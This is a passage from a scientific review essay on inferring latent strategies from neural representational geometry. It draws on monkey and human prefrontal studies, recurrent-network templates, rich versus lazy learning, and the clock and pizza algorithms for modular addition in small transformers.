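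Inferring a strategy from the geometry is harder. Monkey 1 can't have solved the task by using an abstract code for shape, because shape doesn't determine the answer. Fascianelli and colleagues infer a lookup table from the prominence of the individual cues and the higher shattering dimensionality. Both are consistent with a lookup table, but a high-dimensional geometry can support a rule equally well, and some of the decodable information may have no effect on the choice. For artificial networks, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) distinguishes individual differences in geometry that may be inconsequential from those that reflect different computations. No one stimulated or silenced the monkeys' neurons to find out which kind of difference they showed.

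The reaction times are some evidence that the geometry matters, since shape affected Monkey 1's behaviour as well as its neurons. But they don't establish how shape affected its behaviour. Coloured squares may be more conspicuous than grey rectangles, as Fascianelli and colleagues suggest, and a conspicuous cue could speed up a response under any strategy. However, Monkey 2 saw the same cues and its reaction times showed no significant effect of shape, so conspicuousness alone would not explain the difference between the animals.

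The reaction times also show that the monkeys behaved differently despite their equal scores. The study therefore demonstrates that geometry can lead researchers to a behavioural difference that the usual score does not capture. It leaves open whether geometry could distinguish two animals whose behaviour matched in every measurable way.

Fascianelli and colleagues predict that Monkey 2 would learn a version of the task with the same two rules and new cues faster than Monkey 1, because Monkey 2 could attach each new cue to an existing group, "stay" or "shift". They did not test this, which they name as a limitation of the study. Monkeys are capable of such transfer. In an experiment that the paper cites, monkeys that had learned to avoid repeating a choice among objects applied the same rule to locations within a single session.

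If Monkey 2 did better on a test with new cues, it might simply be the more adaptable animal. The geometry suggests a second test on which Monkey 1 should do better. If rectangles now meant "stay" and squares "shift", a linear readout of Monkey 1's existing activity could separate the two groups immediately, but a linear readout of Monkey 2's could not. If each monkey did better on the test that suited its geometry, general ability would be a poor explanation.

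Wójcik and colleagues made the comparison across cues that the stay-or-shift analysis lacked. After their macaques had learned one pair of colours, the researchers introduced a second pair with the same meanings. Looking away early on trials that would bring no reward was a sign of learning in this task, and the animals did this more selectively in their first sessions with the new colours than in their first sessions with the old ones. The neural code for the XOR variable carried over between the two pairs almost immediately, but the code for what the colours meant took weeks to align. By the end, a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked about as well on the other.

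The early advantage fits the idea that an abstract code helps with new cues, but by then the animals also knew the procedure and the shapes, which had not changed. Because the researchers pooled the neurons of both macaques, we can't tell from the results whether the animal with the more abstract code learned the new colours faster.

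## Candidate strategies for updating working memory

Fascianelli and colleagues measured the geometry first and then asked which strategy might have produced it. Researchers can also start by listing the strategies that could solve a task, training recurrent networks to use each one, and finding which network's geometry most resembles the brain's. Each network shows what neural activity might look like if the subject used that strategy.

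A 2025 preprint, *Inferring Latent Behavioral Strategy from the Representational Geometry of Prefrontal Cortex Activity*, applies this method to monkeys that had to update their working memory, the short-term store of information needed for a task. The candidate strategies are *latent*, meaning that they produce the same observable behaviour. The researchers compared networks trained on different strategies with activity from the lateral prefrontal cortex and the prearcuate cortex. Activity patterns in both regions aligned with only one of the proposed strategies, which suggests that the monkeys used it. The agreement between regions makes the match less likely to be an accident of electrode placement. But both comparisons used the same list of candidates, so the agreement doesn't rule out a strategy that wasn't tested.

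### Two ways to update a memory

A simple example shows how latent strategies can differ in their geometry. In an *n-back* task, the subject sees a series of stimuli and has to report the one shown n steps earlier. *Neural correlates of memory updating in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2025), a separate study, trained macaques on a version with locations and eye movements. Suppose that each stimulus appears on the left (x = −1) or the right (x = +1), and that the subject must always look to where the previous one appeared. Let u and v be two perpendicular directions of length one in the activity space. Here are two invented strategies:

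- *Shifting.* The newest location is always stored along u and the previous one along v, so the pattern at step t is r(t) = x(t)·u + x(t−1)·v. Each new stimulus pushes the older location from u to v.
- *Alternating.* Each location stays where it was first stored, and the new one overwrites the oldest. The pattern is the same as above at odd steps, but at even steps it is r(t) = x(t)·v + x(t−1)·u.

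Both strategies give the right answer for every sequence. They also have the same similarity matrix at any single step, because swapping u and v leaves the distances unchanged. They differ only across an update. Under shifting, the dot product of r(t) and r(t+1) is x(t)·x(t+1) + x(t−1)·x(t), which averages 0 over random sequences. Under alternating, it is 1 + x(t−1)·x(t+1), which averages 1. Researchers could therefore tell the strategies apart with a matrix that includes patterns from both before and after an update.

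Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023), in *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, describe an experiment in which macaques held two items in memory until a cue indicated which one mattered. Before the cue, the lateral prefrontal cortex stored the items along independent sets of directions of neural activity. After the cue, the selected item rotated into the same set of directions regardless of which item it was, which may allow one readout to serve for both. The same rotation emerged in recurrent networks that Piwek and colleagues trained on an equivalent task.

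To build templates, however, researchers need to control which strategy a network learns. Rewarding correct answers isn't enough, since every latent strategy leads to the same reward. One option is to change the target behaviour. In *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, monkeys chose between two options whose values switched partway through a block. The researchers trained networks to switch when a model of the monkeys' inferences predicted that the animals would switch, a few trials after the evidence pointed to a reversal. Another option is to change what the network must output. *Stimulus representation in human frontal cortex supports flexible control in working memory* (2025) compares two types of network that differ only in the output layer. One must preserve the stimulus itself, even though the subject may need only its category. But such a requirement also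 shapes the geometry directly, so a match with the brain may reflect the added output rather than the intended strategy.

### Storing the cue or storing what to do next

Ehrlich and Murray (2019), in *Unifying Neural Delay Representations in Cognitive Tasks*, described candidate strategies in enough detail to show which comparisons would distinguish them. In their *conditional delayed logic* task, the subject sees one of ten rules, then cue A, and after a delay, cue B. Each cue is 0 or 1, and the correct response is the result of applying the rule to both cues. Under the AND rule, for example, the correct response is 1 only if both cues are 1.

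During the delay, a subject could remember cue A (a retrospective code) or prepare a response (a prospective code). Ehrlich and Murray propose a third possibility, a *contingency representation*, which stores the correct response to each possible cue B. They write it as a pair, with the response to B = 0 first and the response to B = 1 second. The table shows these pairs for three of the rules.

| Rule and cue A | Remembered cue | Prepared response | Contingency |
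|---|---|---|---|
| AND, 0 | 0 | 0 | [0,0] |
| AND, 1 | 1 | none yet | [0,1] |
| OR, 0 | 0 | none yet | [0,1] |
| OR, 1 | 1 | 1 | [1,1] |
| XOR, 0 | 0 | none yet | [0,1] |
| XOR, 1 | 1 | none yet | [1,0] |

The second and third rows have different rules and cues but the same contingency. Their activity patterns should be close together if the brain stores contingencies and far apart if it stores the cue. The last two rows distinguish contingencies from prepared responses, because their contingencies are opposite but no response can be prepared in either case.

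Experiments with only one or two rules usually can't distinguish these strategies. Under the rule "report cue A", a cue of 0 always leads to [0,0] and a cue of 1 to [1,1], so a neuron that codes contingency looks like a neuron that remembers the cue. If the experimenter adds the opposite rule, "report the reverse of cue A", the same neuron appears to code the planned response. With AND and NOR (respond 1 only if both cues are 0), it can seem tuned to a mixture of rule and cue. Ehrlich and Murray argue that this could explain why different laboratories have reported memory, planning and rule neurons in the prefrontal cortex.

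A single recurrent network was trained on all ten rules without specifying what it should store. A clustering algorithm applied to the network's activity grouped trials by contingency better than by cue, rule or response. The activity was then perturbed slightly just before cue B. Perturbations along the directions that code contingency impaired performance significantly more than equally large ones in other directions, so the network was using the contingency code to perform the task.

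The ten rules and two values of cue A make twenty conditions but only four contingencies. If the contingencies sat at the corners of a square, the participation ratio over the twenty conditions would be about 1.9. It would be 19 if the conditions had twenty unrelated patterns, all equally far apart. Ehrlich and Murray therefore predict low-dimensional brain activity and a similarity matrix organized by contingency.

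So far the evidence from living subjects is behavioural. Human participants saw cue A for 200 milliseconds and waited a second for cue B, with the rule on screen throughout. They responded faster after a cue A of 1 than after a 0 under the OR rule, and the reverse under AND. In general, they were faster when the contingency was [0,0] or [1,1], and contingency explained significantly more of the variance in response times than rule, cue or response did. In *Geometry of neural computation unifies working memory and planning*, Ehrlich and Murray (2022) reason that if people stored only the cue, they would have the same work left to do at cue B whatever cue A had been. They conclude that human behaviour fits contingency representations and not traditional sensory models.

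The response times are weaker evidence for contingencies in particular. In the [0,0] and [1,1] cases, cue A alone determines the answer. A person who prepared a response in those cases, and otherwise just remembered the cue, would also be faster in them. So would someone who stored the cue, checked it first when cue B appeared, and stopped if it was decisive. Neural recordings could distinguish these strategies, because only the contingency code represents "AND, 1" and "OR, 0" alike while representing the two XOR conditions differently.

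### Networks that only seem to follow a strategy

Tsuda and colleagues studied the *Match-First* task, in which a subject sees a sequence of cues and has to say whether the last one matches the first. Wittig and colleagues had earlier found that monkeys and humans were both good at such tasks but made different errors. With four cues, a subject can be misled if the last cue repeats the second or the third. Humans made both mistakes about equally often, which suggests that they selectively remembered the first cue. Monkeys were misled more often by the second cue than by the third. This looked like a *recency-based* strategy, in which the answer depends on how long ago the final cue last appeared, but it turned out to be something else.

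Tsuda and colleagues trained networks of 5 to 500 units by reinforcement, rewarding only correct answers. On this task, the networks first behaved randomly, then showed the same pattern of errors as monkeys, and with more training showed the same pattern as humans. The two species might therefore be at different points of the same learning process. This remains a hypothesis, because monkeys train for months and humans receive verbal instructions, while the networks were taught in neither way.

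At the monkey-like stage, the networks were not judging recency, since their errors depended on which cue came first. There were five possible cues, numbered 1 to 5. Of the errors on sequences in which cue 1 appeared second and last, 68 per cent occurred when cue 2 came first and 0.3 per cent when cue 5 did. If the networks had been judging recency, each of the four possible first cues should have accounted for a quarter of these errors.

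The geometry explains why. The networks received each cue as a number, and their activity came to order the sequences by the first cue along one direction and by the second cue along another. If a is the first cue, b the second and θ the angle between the two directions, a simplified picture of the position along the first direction is

position = a + k·b·cos θ,

where k is the relative strength of the second cue. At a right angle the second cue drops out. At a smaller angle it leaks in, so a sequence that starts 2, 1 lies closer to the sequences that start with 1 than one that starts 2, 5 does, and the network more easily mistakes it for a true match. Across ten networks with 25 units each, the angle averaged 38.5 degrees after 20,000 training trials, when the monkey-like errors were present, and 61.5 degrees after 50,000, when they had faded. The explanation also predicts that the recency-like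 pattern should appear only for cues at the ends of the range. Tsuda and colleagues found it for cues 1 and 5 but not for 2, 3 or 4.

They also tried to make networks use recency by rewarding "match" responses to the misleading sequences, and rewarded them more when the repeated cue was the second. The networks learned the task faster and made more of the monkey-like errors, but the errors still depended heavily on the identity of the first cue. When building templates, then, rewarding a network for the behavior a strategy would produce doesn't ensure that the network uses that strategy.

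A further experiment gave each cue its own input unit, so that no two cues were numerically closer than any other two. Averaged over ten networks, the errors looked like true recency, with each first cue contributing about a quarter of them. But within individual networks the errors were very uneven, and the pattern differed from network to network. In every network, sequences were confused more often when their first cues had similar activity patterns (the correlation between distance and error rate averaged −0.68). A template based on one network may therefore include patterns specific to that network.

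### When the best match is the wrong strategy

A comparison with templates can only rank the strategies that someone thought of. Suppose the recorded neurons hold only the prepared response in Ehrlich and Murray's task, while another area remembers the cue. A researcher who hasn't considered this compares the neurons with templates for cue, rule and contingency. The six conditions in the table form 15 pairs, and each template implies whether the two conditions in a pair should have the same pattern. The contingency template matches the neurons on 12 pairs, the rule template on 8 and the cue template on 7. Contingency therefore ranks first by a wide margin, even though it is the wrong strategy. All three of its mismatches involve "XOR, 1", so someone who examined the individual entries of the matrix could see the error. It would also help to know how well a perfect template could match the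 data, given the noise in the recordings. If two halves of the neural data resemble each other much more than either resembles the top-ranked template, the list of candidate strategies is incomplete.

The match may also depend on how a network is built. *Maintenance and transformation of representational formats during working memory prioritization* (2024) compared prefrontal activity with three image-recognition networks. After a cue indicated which remembered item mattered, the activity matched the two recurrent networks but not the purely feedforward one. Tests on control networks with equal numbers of parameters confirmed that recurrence made the difference. One strategy's template could therefore match the brain better than another's only because its architecture is more brain-like. Settings such as the noise in the units and the penalty on high activity could have the same effect. *Effects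 of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* (2025) examines how these two settings influence geometry. A fair test would train several networks for each strategy, in several architectures and with the same range of settings, and check that strategy predicts the match better than architecture or settings do. Even then, a perfect match would not prove that the brain and the network compute the same thing, because networks with different functions can provably share a geometry.

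Averaging over trials can also hide a mixture of strategies. *Adaptive problem solving in the primate frontal cortex* (2026) recorded from animals solving mazes and found two distinct patterns of neural dynamics, one consistent with a hierarchical strategy and the other with a sequential one. The use of these strategies varied across trials. A behavioural model based on the strategies inferred from the neurons explained the animals' choices better than models with one fixed strategy. The behaviour therefore gives some support to the neural inference, but this kind of support is unavailable when the strategies lead to identical choices.

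An intervention could distinguish latent strategies by making them produce different errors. In the left-right example, disrupting activity along u would always damage the memory of the newest location if the subject was shifting. If the subject was alternating, the same disruption would damage the memory of the newest location at odd steps and of the previous location at even steps.

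## Context-dependent choices learned in two ways

Researchers can get templates for two strategies from a single task and network design by varying the size of the initial weights. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) did this in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, using a task in which a context cue indicates which of two features matters. They then looked for the resulting geometries in human brain activity.

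Participants saw pictures of trees with five levels of leaf density and five of branch density. A coloured frame indicated which of two gardens the tree was for. In one garden only leaf density determined whether a tree would grow, and in the other only branch density did, so the same tree could be worth planting in one but not the other. Participants chose to plant or reject each tree and had to discover the rules from rewards and penalties.

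### A random mixture or a gate

To see how a network can solve this, give each feature two values. Let x = ±1 stand for many or few leaves, y = ±1 for many or few branches, and k for the garden, with k = +1 where leaves matter and k = −1 where branches matter. If +1 means "plant", the correct response is

½(x + y + kx − ky),

which equals x in the leaf garden and y in the branch garden. A linear readout of x, y and k can't produce the products kx and ky, and no choice of weights gets all eight conditions right. When the two features disagree, the task is an XOR of feature and garden.

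A hidden layer has to supply the products. Take a hidden unit that adds x and k and outputs zero if the sum is negative (a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU). For these inputs,

max(0, x + k) = ½(1 + x + k + kx),

so its output contains some of the product kx. In a network with large initial weights, the hidden units combine x, y and k in arbitrary proportions, and many of them contain a little of one product or another. With enough such units, a readout can add up the right amounts of kx and ky and cancel the rest. This is the lazy solution. Its hidden activity keeps the arrangement of the inputs, a full grid of trees for each garden.

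With small initial weights, training builds the hidden units themselves. In an idealised form, two are enough:

h₁ = max(0, x + k), h₂ = max(0, y − k), response = h₁ + h₂ − 1.

In the leaf garden, h₁ follows the leaves and h₂ is zero whatever the branches look like. In the branch garden, h₂ follows the branches and h₁ is zero. The context thus gates the two features. In the activity space, trees in the leaf garden lie along one axis and trees in the branch garden lie along a perpendicular one. Two trees in the same garden that differ only in the irrelevant feature are at the same point. Trained networks don't compress the irrelevant feature completely, so each garden's trees form a narrow rectangle. Flesch and colleagues call the geometry *orthogonal* when the long sides of the two rectangles are perpendicular.

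### What the initial weights changed

The networks had 100 ReLU hidden units and saw blurred blobs instead of trees, with horizontal and vertical position as the two features. Flesch and colleagues trained 30 networks at each of several initial weight scales, from 0.01 (rich) to 3 (lazy). The grid best fitted the lazy networks, and the orthogonal arrangement best fitted the rich ones.

Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster than rich networks, but rich networks were more accurate when the researchers added noise to the input. The rich networks' hidden activity was also somewhat lower-dimensional. Six principal components explained 95 per cent of its variance, compared with nine for the lazy networks. The difference was larger in the number of components needed to keep performance at ceiling, which was three of the six for a rich network and eight of the nine for a lazy one.

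Silencing units confirmed that the rich networks used the gate. Up to about 60 per cent of their hidden units responded in only one context. When the researchers silenced these, accuracy dropped to about 70 per cent, roughly what a single boundary for both contexts would achieve. Silencing the units that responded in both contexts did not lower accuracy. In lazy networks, it made little difference which group the researchers silenced. These results are causal evidence that the two geometries go with different ways of solving the task in these networks. The stay-or-shift study had no such evidence for its two monkeys.

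Varying the initial weights is only one way to obtain the two solutions. A network that started with large weights also reached the rich solution when training included a penalty on large weights. Flesch and colleagues therefore don't treat the initial weights as a model of how neurons are connected before learning.

### Trees in the scanner

The human participants practised for more than a thousand trials before taking the main test in a brain scanner. Their accuracy rose from 64 per cent at baseline to 88 per cent. The scanner measured blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, and the researchers compared the patterns in this signal with the similarity matrices that each geometry predicts.

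The orthogonal arrangement fitted best in the dorsolateral prefrontal, mid-cingulate and posterior parietal cortex. In early visual cortex, the similarities depended mainly on branch density in both gardens. In that area, a decoder trained on a feature in the garden where it was relevant also worked in the other garden. This transfer was unreliable in the frontal and parietal areas, as expected if they had compressed the irrelevant feature. Finger movements don't explain the result, because the buttons for "plant" and "reject" switched randomly between trials.

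A simple count of dimensions would have suggested that people had not learned richly. Explaining 95 per cent of the variance took 9 components in early visual cortex but between 15 and 19 in the frontal and parietal areas. Flesch and colleagues therefore removed components step by step and found that two were enough to detect the orthogonal arrangement, with no benefit from keeping more than six. This shows that the task structure occupies few dimensions, but not that the activity as a whole does, although noise may account for some of the excess. The evidence for rich learning in people comes more from the arrangement of the conditions than from their dimensionality.

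Participants whose frontal and parietal patterns better fitted the orthogonal model also applied category boundaries closer to the true ones (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.38). They may have used a better strategy than the other participants, or been further along in learning the same one.

Flesch and colleagues found a similar geometry in earlier recordings from the frontal eye fields of a monkey that judged either the colour or the motion of dots. A second monkey's neurons mostly followed one feature in both contexts. A correction to the paper reports that some figures had the colour and motion labels switched, which doesn't affect whether the two directions are perpendicular. The geometry was more like a grid early in each trial and became orthogonal in the second half. Visual and frontal areas may also differ only in degree. *Adaptive stretching of representations across brain regions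 and deep learning model layers*, which analyses a similar task in monkeys, found that activity stretched along the relevant feature in all six areas examined, including visual ones, but most clearly in frontal areas.

### From the first session onwards

The scans came after training, so they can't show whether the participants' brains had started with something more like a grid. Wójcik and colleagues could look for such a change because they recorded from two macaques starting in the first session. In their XOR task, colour was the context for shape. After blue, a square predicted juice and a diamond did not, and after green this was reversed. The shape could also be wide or narrow, but its width did not predict juice.

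In the first experiment, the researchers recorded 376 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex. They moved the electrodes before each session to sample new cells, so they followed the population rather than individual neurons. They divided the sessions into four stages and compared each stage with two idealised populations: a *random* one, whose neurons respond to arbitrary mixtures of colour, shape and their XOR combination, and a *minimal* one, whose neurons respond only to the XOR. The recorded population was indistinguishable from the random one in the first stage and had moved significantly towards the minimal one by the last. Shattering dimensionality also fell, the share of variance on the first principal component rose from 47 to 58 per cent, and width became harder to decode.

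Over the same period, CCGP for the XOR variable rose, as expected if the population was moving from random to minimal. But in this task the XOR variable is the same as the reward, so neurons that signalled the expectation of juice, or prepared the mouth for it, would produce the same rise without any abstract code for the rule.

The second experiment, with a new pair of colours that had the same meanings, avoids this problem. Each colour led to a reward equally often, so before the shape appeared the animals had no basis for expecting juice or preparing a movement. The relevant variable in this period is the context, meaning which shape will be rewarded. Ordinary decoding of the context stayed about the same throughout, but its code took weeks to align across the two colour pairs, so learning changed the format of information that was already present. In the first stage, a neuron's preference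 between the old colours was not significantly correlated with its preference between the new ones (r = −0.15). By the last stage, the correlation was 0.37. Shattering dimensionality in this period also fell.

The researchers also reanalysed recordings from four other monkeys that had learned to report whether two shapes matched, which is another XOR problem. Correct "match" and "no match" trials were both rewarded, and selectivity again moved towards the minimal pattern.

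None of this shows whether the macaques memorised the four colour-shape pairs or used the colour to decide what the shape would mean. Wójcik and colleagues examined the animals' habit of looking away on unrewarded trials. As learning progressed, a change of colour from the previous trial disrupted this habit more, whereas a change of shape had no such effect. This favours the second strategy. A purely minimal code after the shape appears would fit either strategy, because it contains only the result.

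### Irrelevant information has a price

*Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* offers a reason for the change. It describes recurrent networks trained on the same XOR task to minimise

prediction error + (λ/2) · (squared firing rates, summed over the trial),

where λ sets the metabolic cost of activity. The researchers also varied the noise in the units. They trained ten networks at each of 25 combinations of noise and cost, and nearly all the combinations gave high accuracy.

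With little noise and a low penalty on activity, everything was decodable, including width. With moderate values of both, width was only weakly represented, and so was colour before the shape appeared. A mathematical analysis of a simpler linear model explains why. Responding to an irrelevant feature increases the penalty but can't reduce the error, and if the response overlaps with the relevant signal, it also makes that signal harder to read. The ideal amount of irrelevant activity is therefore zero, but when λ is small the pressure towards zero is weak, and training can leave much of that activity in place.

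Colour is a harder case because the network needs it later in the trial. The networks solved this by letting the colour input push units below their firing threshold. Colour then took little or no firing to maintain and was hard to decode, but it still influenced the response to the shape. This is consistent with the monkeys' neurons, which after learning fired no more during the colour period than before it.

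The networks with moderate noise and cost also came closest to the changes in the recordings from Wójcik and colleagues' first experiment. The modelling study and Wójcik and colleagues both find that the representation of width weakened in these recordings, but they differ on XOR decoding. The modelling study finds that it improved from the first half of training to the second, whereas Wójcik and colleagues find no significant change from the first quarter to the last.

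The networks that kept width decodable complicate the inference from geometry to strategy. They were as accurate as the others, and their extra dimensions may reflect low noise and a weak penalty on activity more than a different method.

### Shape from outside and from within

The choice of measure can also hide a difference between rich and lazy networks. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* distinguishes *extrinsic* geometry, the positions of points in the activity space, from *intrinsic* geometry, the distances along the surface that the points form. Rolling up a flat sheet changes its extrinsic geometry but not its intrinsic geometry.

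The paper's method, metric similarity analysis, measures how strongly each network stretches the input surface around every point. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden activity with respect to position on the surface, then G = JᵀJ gives the squared length of any small step after the network has transformed it. For two networks, the method finds the directions in which the ratio of these squared lengths is largest (λ₁) and smallest (λₘ). The local similarity is

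√(λₘ/λ₁),

averaged over the surface. It is 1 if one network stretches everything by the same factor relative to the other.

The two kinds of measure can give different results, as an invented example shows. One sheet is a flat square whose coordinates p₁ and p₂ run from −1 to 1, and the other is the same square with p₁ replaced by p₁ + sin(10πp₁)/(10π). No point moves by more than about 0.03, so the two sheets are almost identical under Procrustes analysis. But the local stretching along p₁ varies between 0 and 2, and the intrinsic similarity is only 0.5.

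Something similar happened in the rich and lazy networks that Procrustes analysis could hardly tell apart. These networks had one hidden layer and sorted points on a square into classes. Only the rich ones concentrated points around the class centres. Representational similarity analysis also found little difference between the two kinds of network, but the difference on the intrinsic measure was large even compared with the variation between random starts.

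Extrinsic measures sometimes detect the difference. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, where the inputs lay on a torus, the participation ratio was lower in rich networks. The intrinsic measure can't distinguish the flat sheet from the rolled-up one, even though the groups of points that a linear readout can separate differ between them. It is also hard to apply to brains because it requires a known input surface and a fitted model of how activity varies along it. Fitting that model usually requires dense sampling, whereas a similarity matrix needs only a handful of conditions.

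### A strategy or a stage of learning

Wójcik and colleagues' results suggest that the same animal can show high dimensionality early in learning and low dimensionality later. Recordings from one macaque in its first week and another in its fifth might therefore have looked like evidence of two individuals with different strategies. The same mistake is possible with the 80 networks in the stay-or-shift study, because those that trained longer tended more towards the rule.

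Yet a high-dimensional code need not be temporary. Flesch and colleagues trained rich and lazy networks for the same number of steps, and both kinds learned the task. Training on error alone stops changing a network once the error is zero, so a lazy network can keep its high-dimensional code. A penalty on weights or activity can keep changing the network after its answers are correct. Wójcik and colleagues saw this in small feedforward networks that received the XOR as one of their inputs. Without a penalty on firing, the units kept a random mixture of responses, but with a high penalty they came to respond only to the XOR. Since firing uses energy in real brains, a high-dimensional code for a fixed task is more likely to be temporary there. An animal whose tasks keep changing may have reason to keep such a code.

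Dimensionality doesn't always fall with training, either. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, trained networks to sort four clusters of inputs into two classes. Groupings the networks had not learned became harder to decode during training if the hidden units used the S-shaped tanh function, but easier if they used ReLU. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) suggests that networks may first quickly learn codes that keep only what each context requires, then develop more general, disentangled codes after more experience or more tasks.

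The parallelism score can rise and then fall in the course of training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved its course exactly for a simple linear network with two binary features. Let ν be the variance along the XOR direction divided by the variance along the direction for shape. The parallelism score for shape is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), which is the formula for the four-stimulus example with ν = c². At the end of learning it becomes

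(1 − √(ν_input · ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_input · ν_target)).

Inputs arranged as a tetrahedron have ν_input = 1. If ν_target is ¼, the final score is ⅓. If the targets encode shape and colour separately, ν_target is 0 and the final score is 1. The initial weights don't appear in the formula and affect only how high the score climbs during training, so two networks that differ midway through training can end up equally abstract. The result applies to a linear network trained without limit, which couldn't solve the garden task.

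Other differences have lasted through all the training anyone has tried. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks on standard neuroscience tasks for 10,000 steps each, varying the structure of the initial connections. By the end, the clouds of activity for different conditions were about equally easy to separate in all the networks, though some networks had wide clouds that varied in few directions and others had narrow clouds that varied in many. But the team also followed an image classifier throughout training, and its geometry passed through at least four phases even though accuracy levelled off early. The geometry may therefore still be changing when networks score equally, so low dimensionality is better evidence of a strategy when repeated recordings show that it has stopped changing.

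## Networks that learn modular addition

For some tasks, researchers can write each candidate algorithm as a formula that predicts the network's activity, then check conclusions drawn from representational geometry against those predictions. Addition modulo p is the best-studied example. Even here, two groups that examined nearly the same networks disagree about whether the networks contain one algorithm or two.

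Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p. On a 12-hour clock p is 12, and 10 + 3 = 1. Because the numbers from 0 to p − 1 repeat in a cycle, they fit on a circle, where adding 1 is always the same rotation. Networks trained on the task usually come to represent each number a as the point

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p.

The whole number k is the *frequency*. With k = 1, the numbers are in order around the circle, and with k = 5, each number is five places past the previous one. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found this circular structure. Most networks learn several circles, each with its own frequency.

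### The clock and the pizza

If p = 12 and k = 1, each step is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1).

The *clock* algorithm adds the two angles, using the identities

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v,
sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v.

For 10 and 3 these give (0.87, 0.5), which is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. The network then scores every candidate answer c by the dot product of this point with E(c). The correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.87. The first step is the difficult one because it multiplies coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, which a linear layer can't do.

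The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at 15 degrees and about 0.26 from the centre. In general the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is also at 15 degrees, but farther out. The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also sum to 1, is at 195 degrees, on the other side of the centre. Doubling the angle brings the two sides together, since 2 × 15 = 30 and 2 × 195 = 390, which is 30 again. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, hence the name.

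A network can double the angle approximately without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. From a midpoint (x, y) it computes

|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2.

For 10 and 3 the result is (0.18, 0.09), which points at 27 degrees, closer to 1 than to any other number. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z).

The two algorithms score a candidate answer c as follows:

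clock: cos w(a + b − c)
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The factor is zero when they are directly opposite. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have sums of 8, 10 and 0, but they all have their midpoint at the centre, so averaging loses the information needed to tell them apart.

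When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. With p = 59 and k = 1, numbers that are 29 apart have a factor of only 0.03. Adding up the scores from several circles solves this problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another. One network described below used the frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For numbers 29 apart, the factors are 0.08, 0.44 and 0.39, so the second and third circles can make up for the small factor on the first.

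Some of the measures introduced earlier can distinguish these representations. The participation ratio cannot, because over all pairs of inputs it is 2 for both the clock's circle of sums and the pizza's disc of midpoints. Their similarity matrices differ, because pairs with the same sum share one point on the circle but can be on opposite sides of the disc. A linear readout can therefore recover the answer from the circle but not from the disc.

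### Two kinds of attention

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this contrast. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found what looked like the clock in a small transformer. A transformer's *attention* mixes information between input positions using weights that depend on the input, so the network can multiply one number's coordinates by the other's. Zhong and colleagues compared ordinary one-layer transformers with ones whose attention weights they fixed at 1, which could only add the two points before the hidden layer. They used p = 59, trained on 80 per cent of the 3,481 pairs, and kept the networks that answered all the remaining pairs correctly.

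They used two measures to classify the networks. *Gradient symmetricity* asks how the score of a candidate answer changes when one shifts the point for a slightly, and how it changes when one shifts the point for b, and takes the cosine between the two effects. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the points, so the effects are identical and the cosine is 1. In the clock algorithm the effect of shifting one point depends on where the other is. *Distance irrelevance* is

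(average spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with equal a − b) / (spread over all pairs),

where spread means standard deviation. It is low when the distance between the numbers largely determines the score, as in the pizza formula, and close to 1 when distance makes no difference.

| | Attention fixed at 1 | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

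These values are for one typical network of each kind. The two intact networks gave identical answers, but they made different errors when Zhong and colleagues deleted all but one or a few of the circles from their embeddings. With one circle left, the fixed-attention network was right on 32.8 per cent of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles left, the fixed-attention network reached 91.4 per cent and the ordinary one 100 per cent.

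They then mixed the two designs in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched from pizza to clock fairly abruptly, and wider networks switched at a higher share. One very wide network was classified as a pizza even with fully ordinary attention. Some networks had intermediate values, possibly because they used some circles one way and some the other. A network with ordinary attention also showed a pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded, so here too, differences between networks may reflect different stages of learning.

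The two algorithms didn't account for all the networks. Only about 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained.

### The argument for one algorithm

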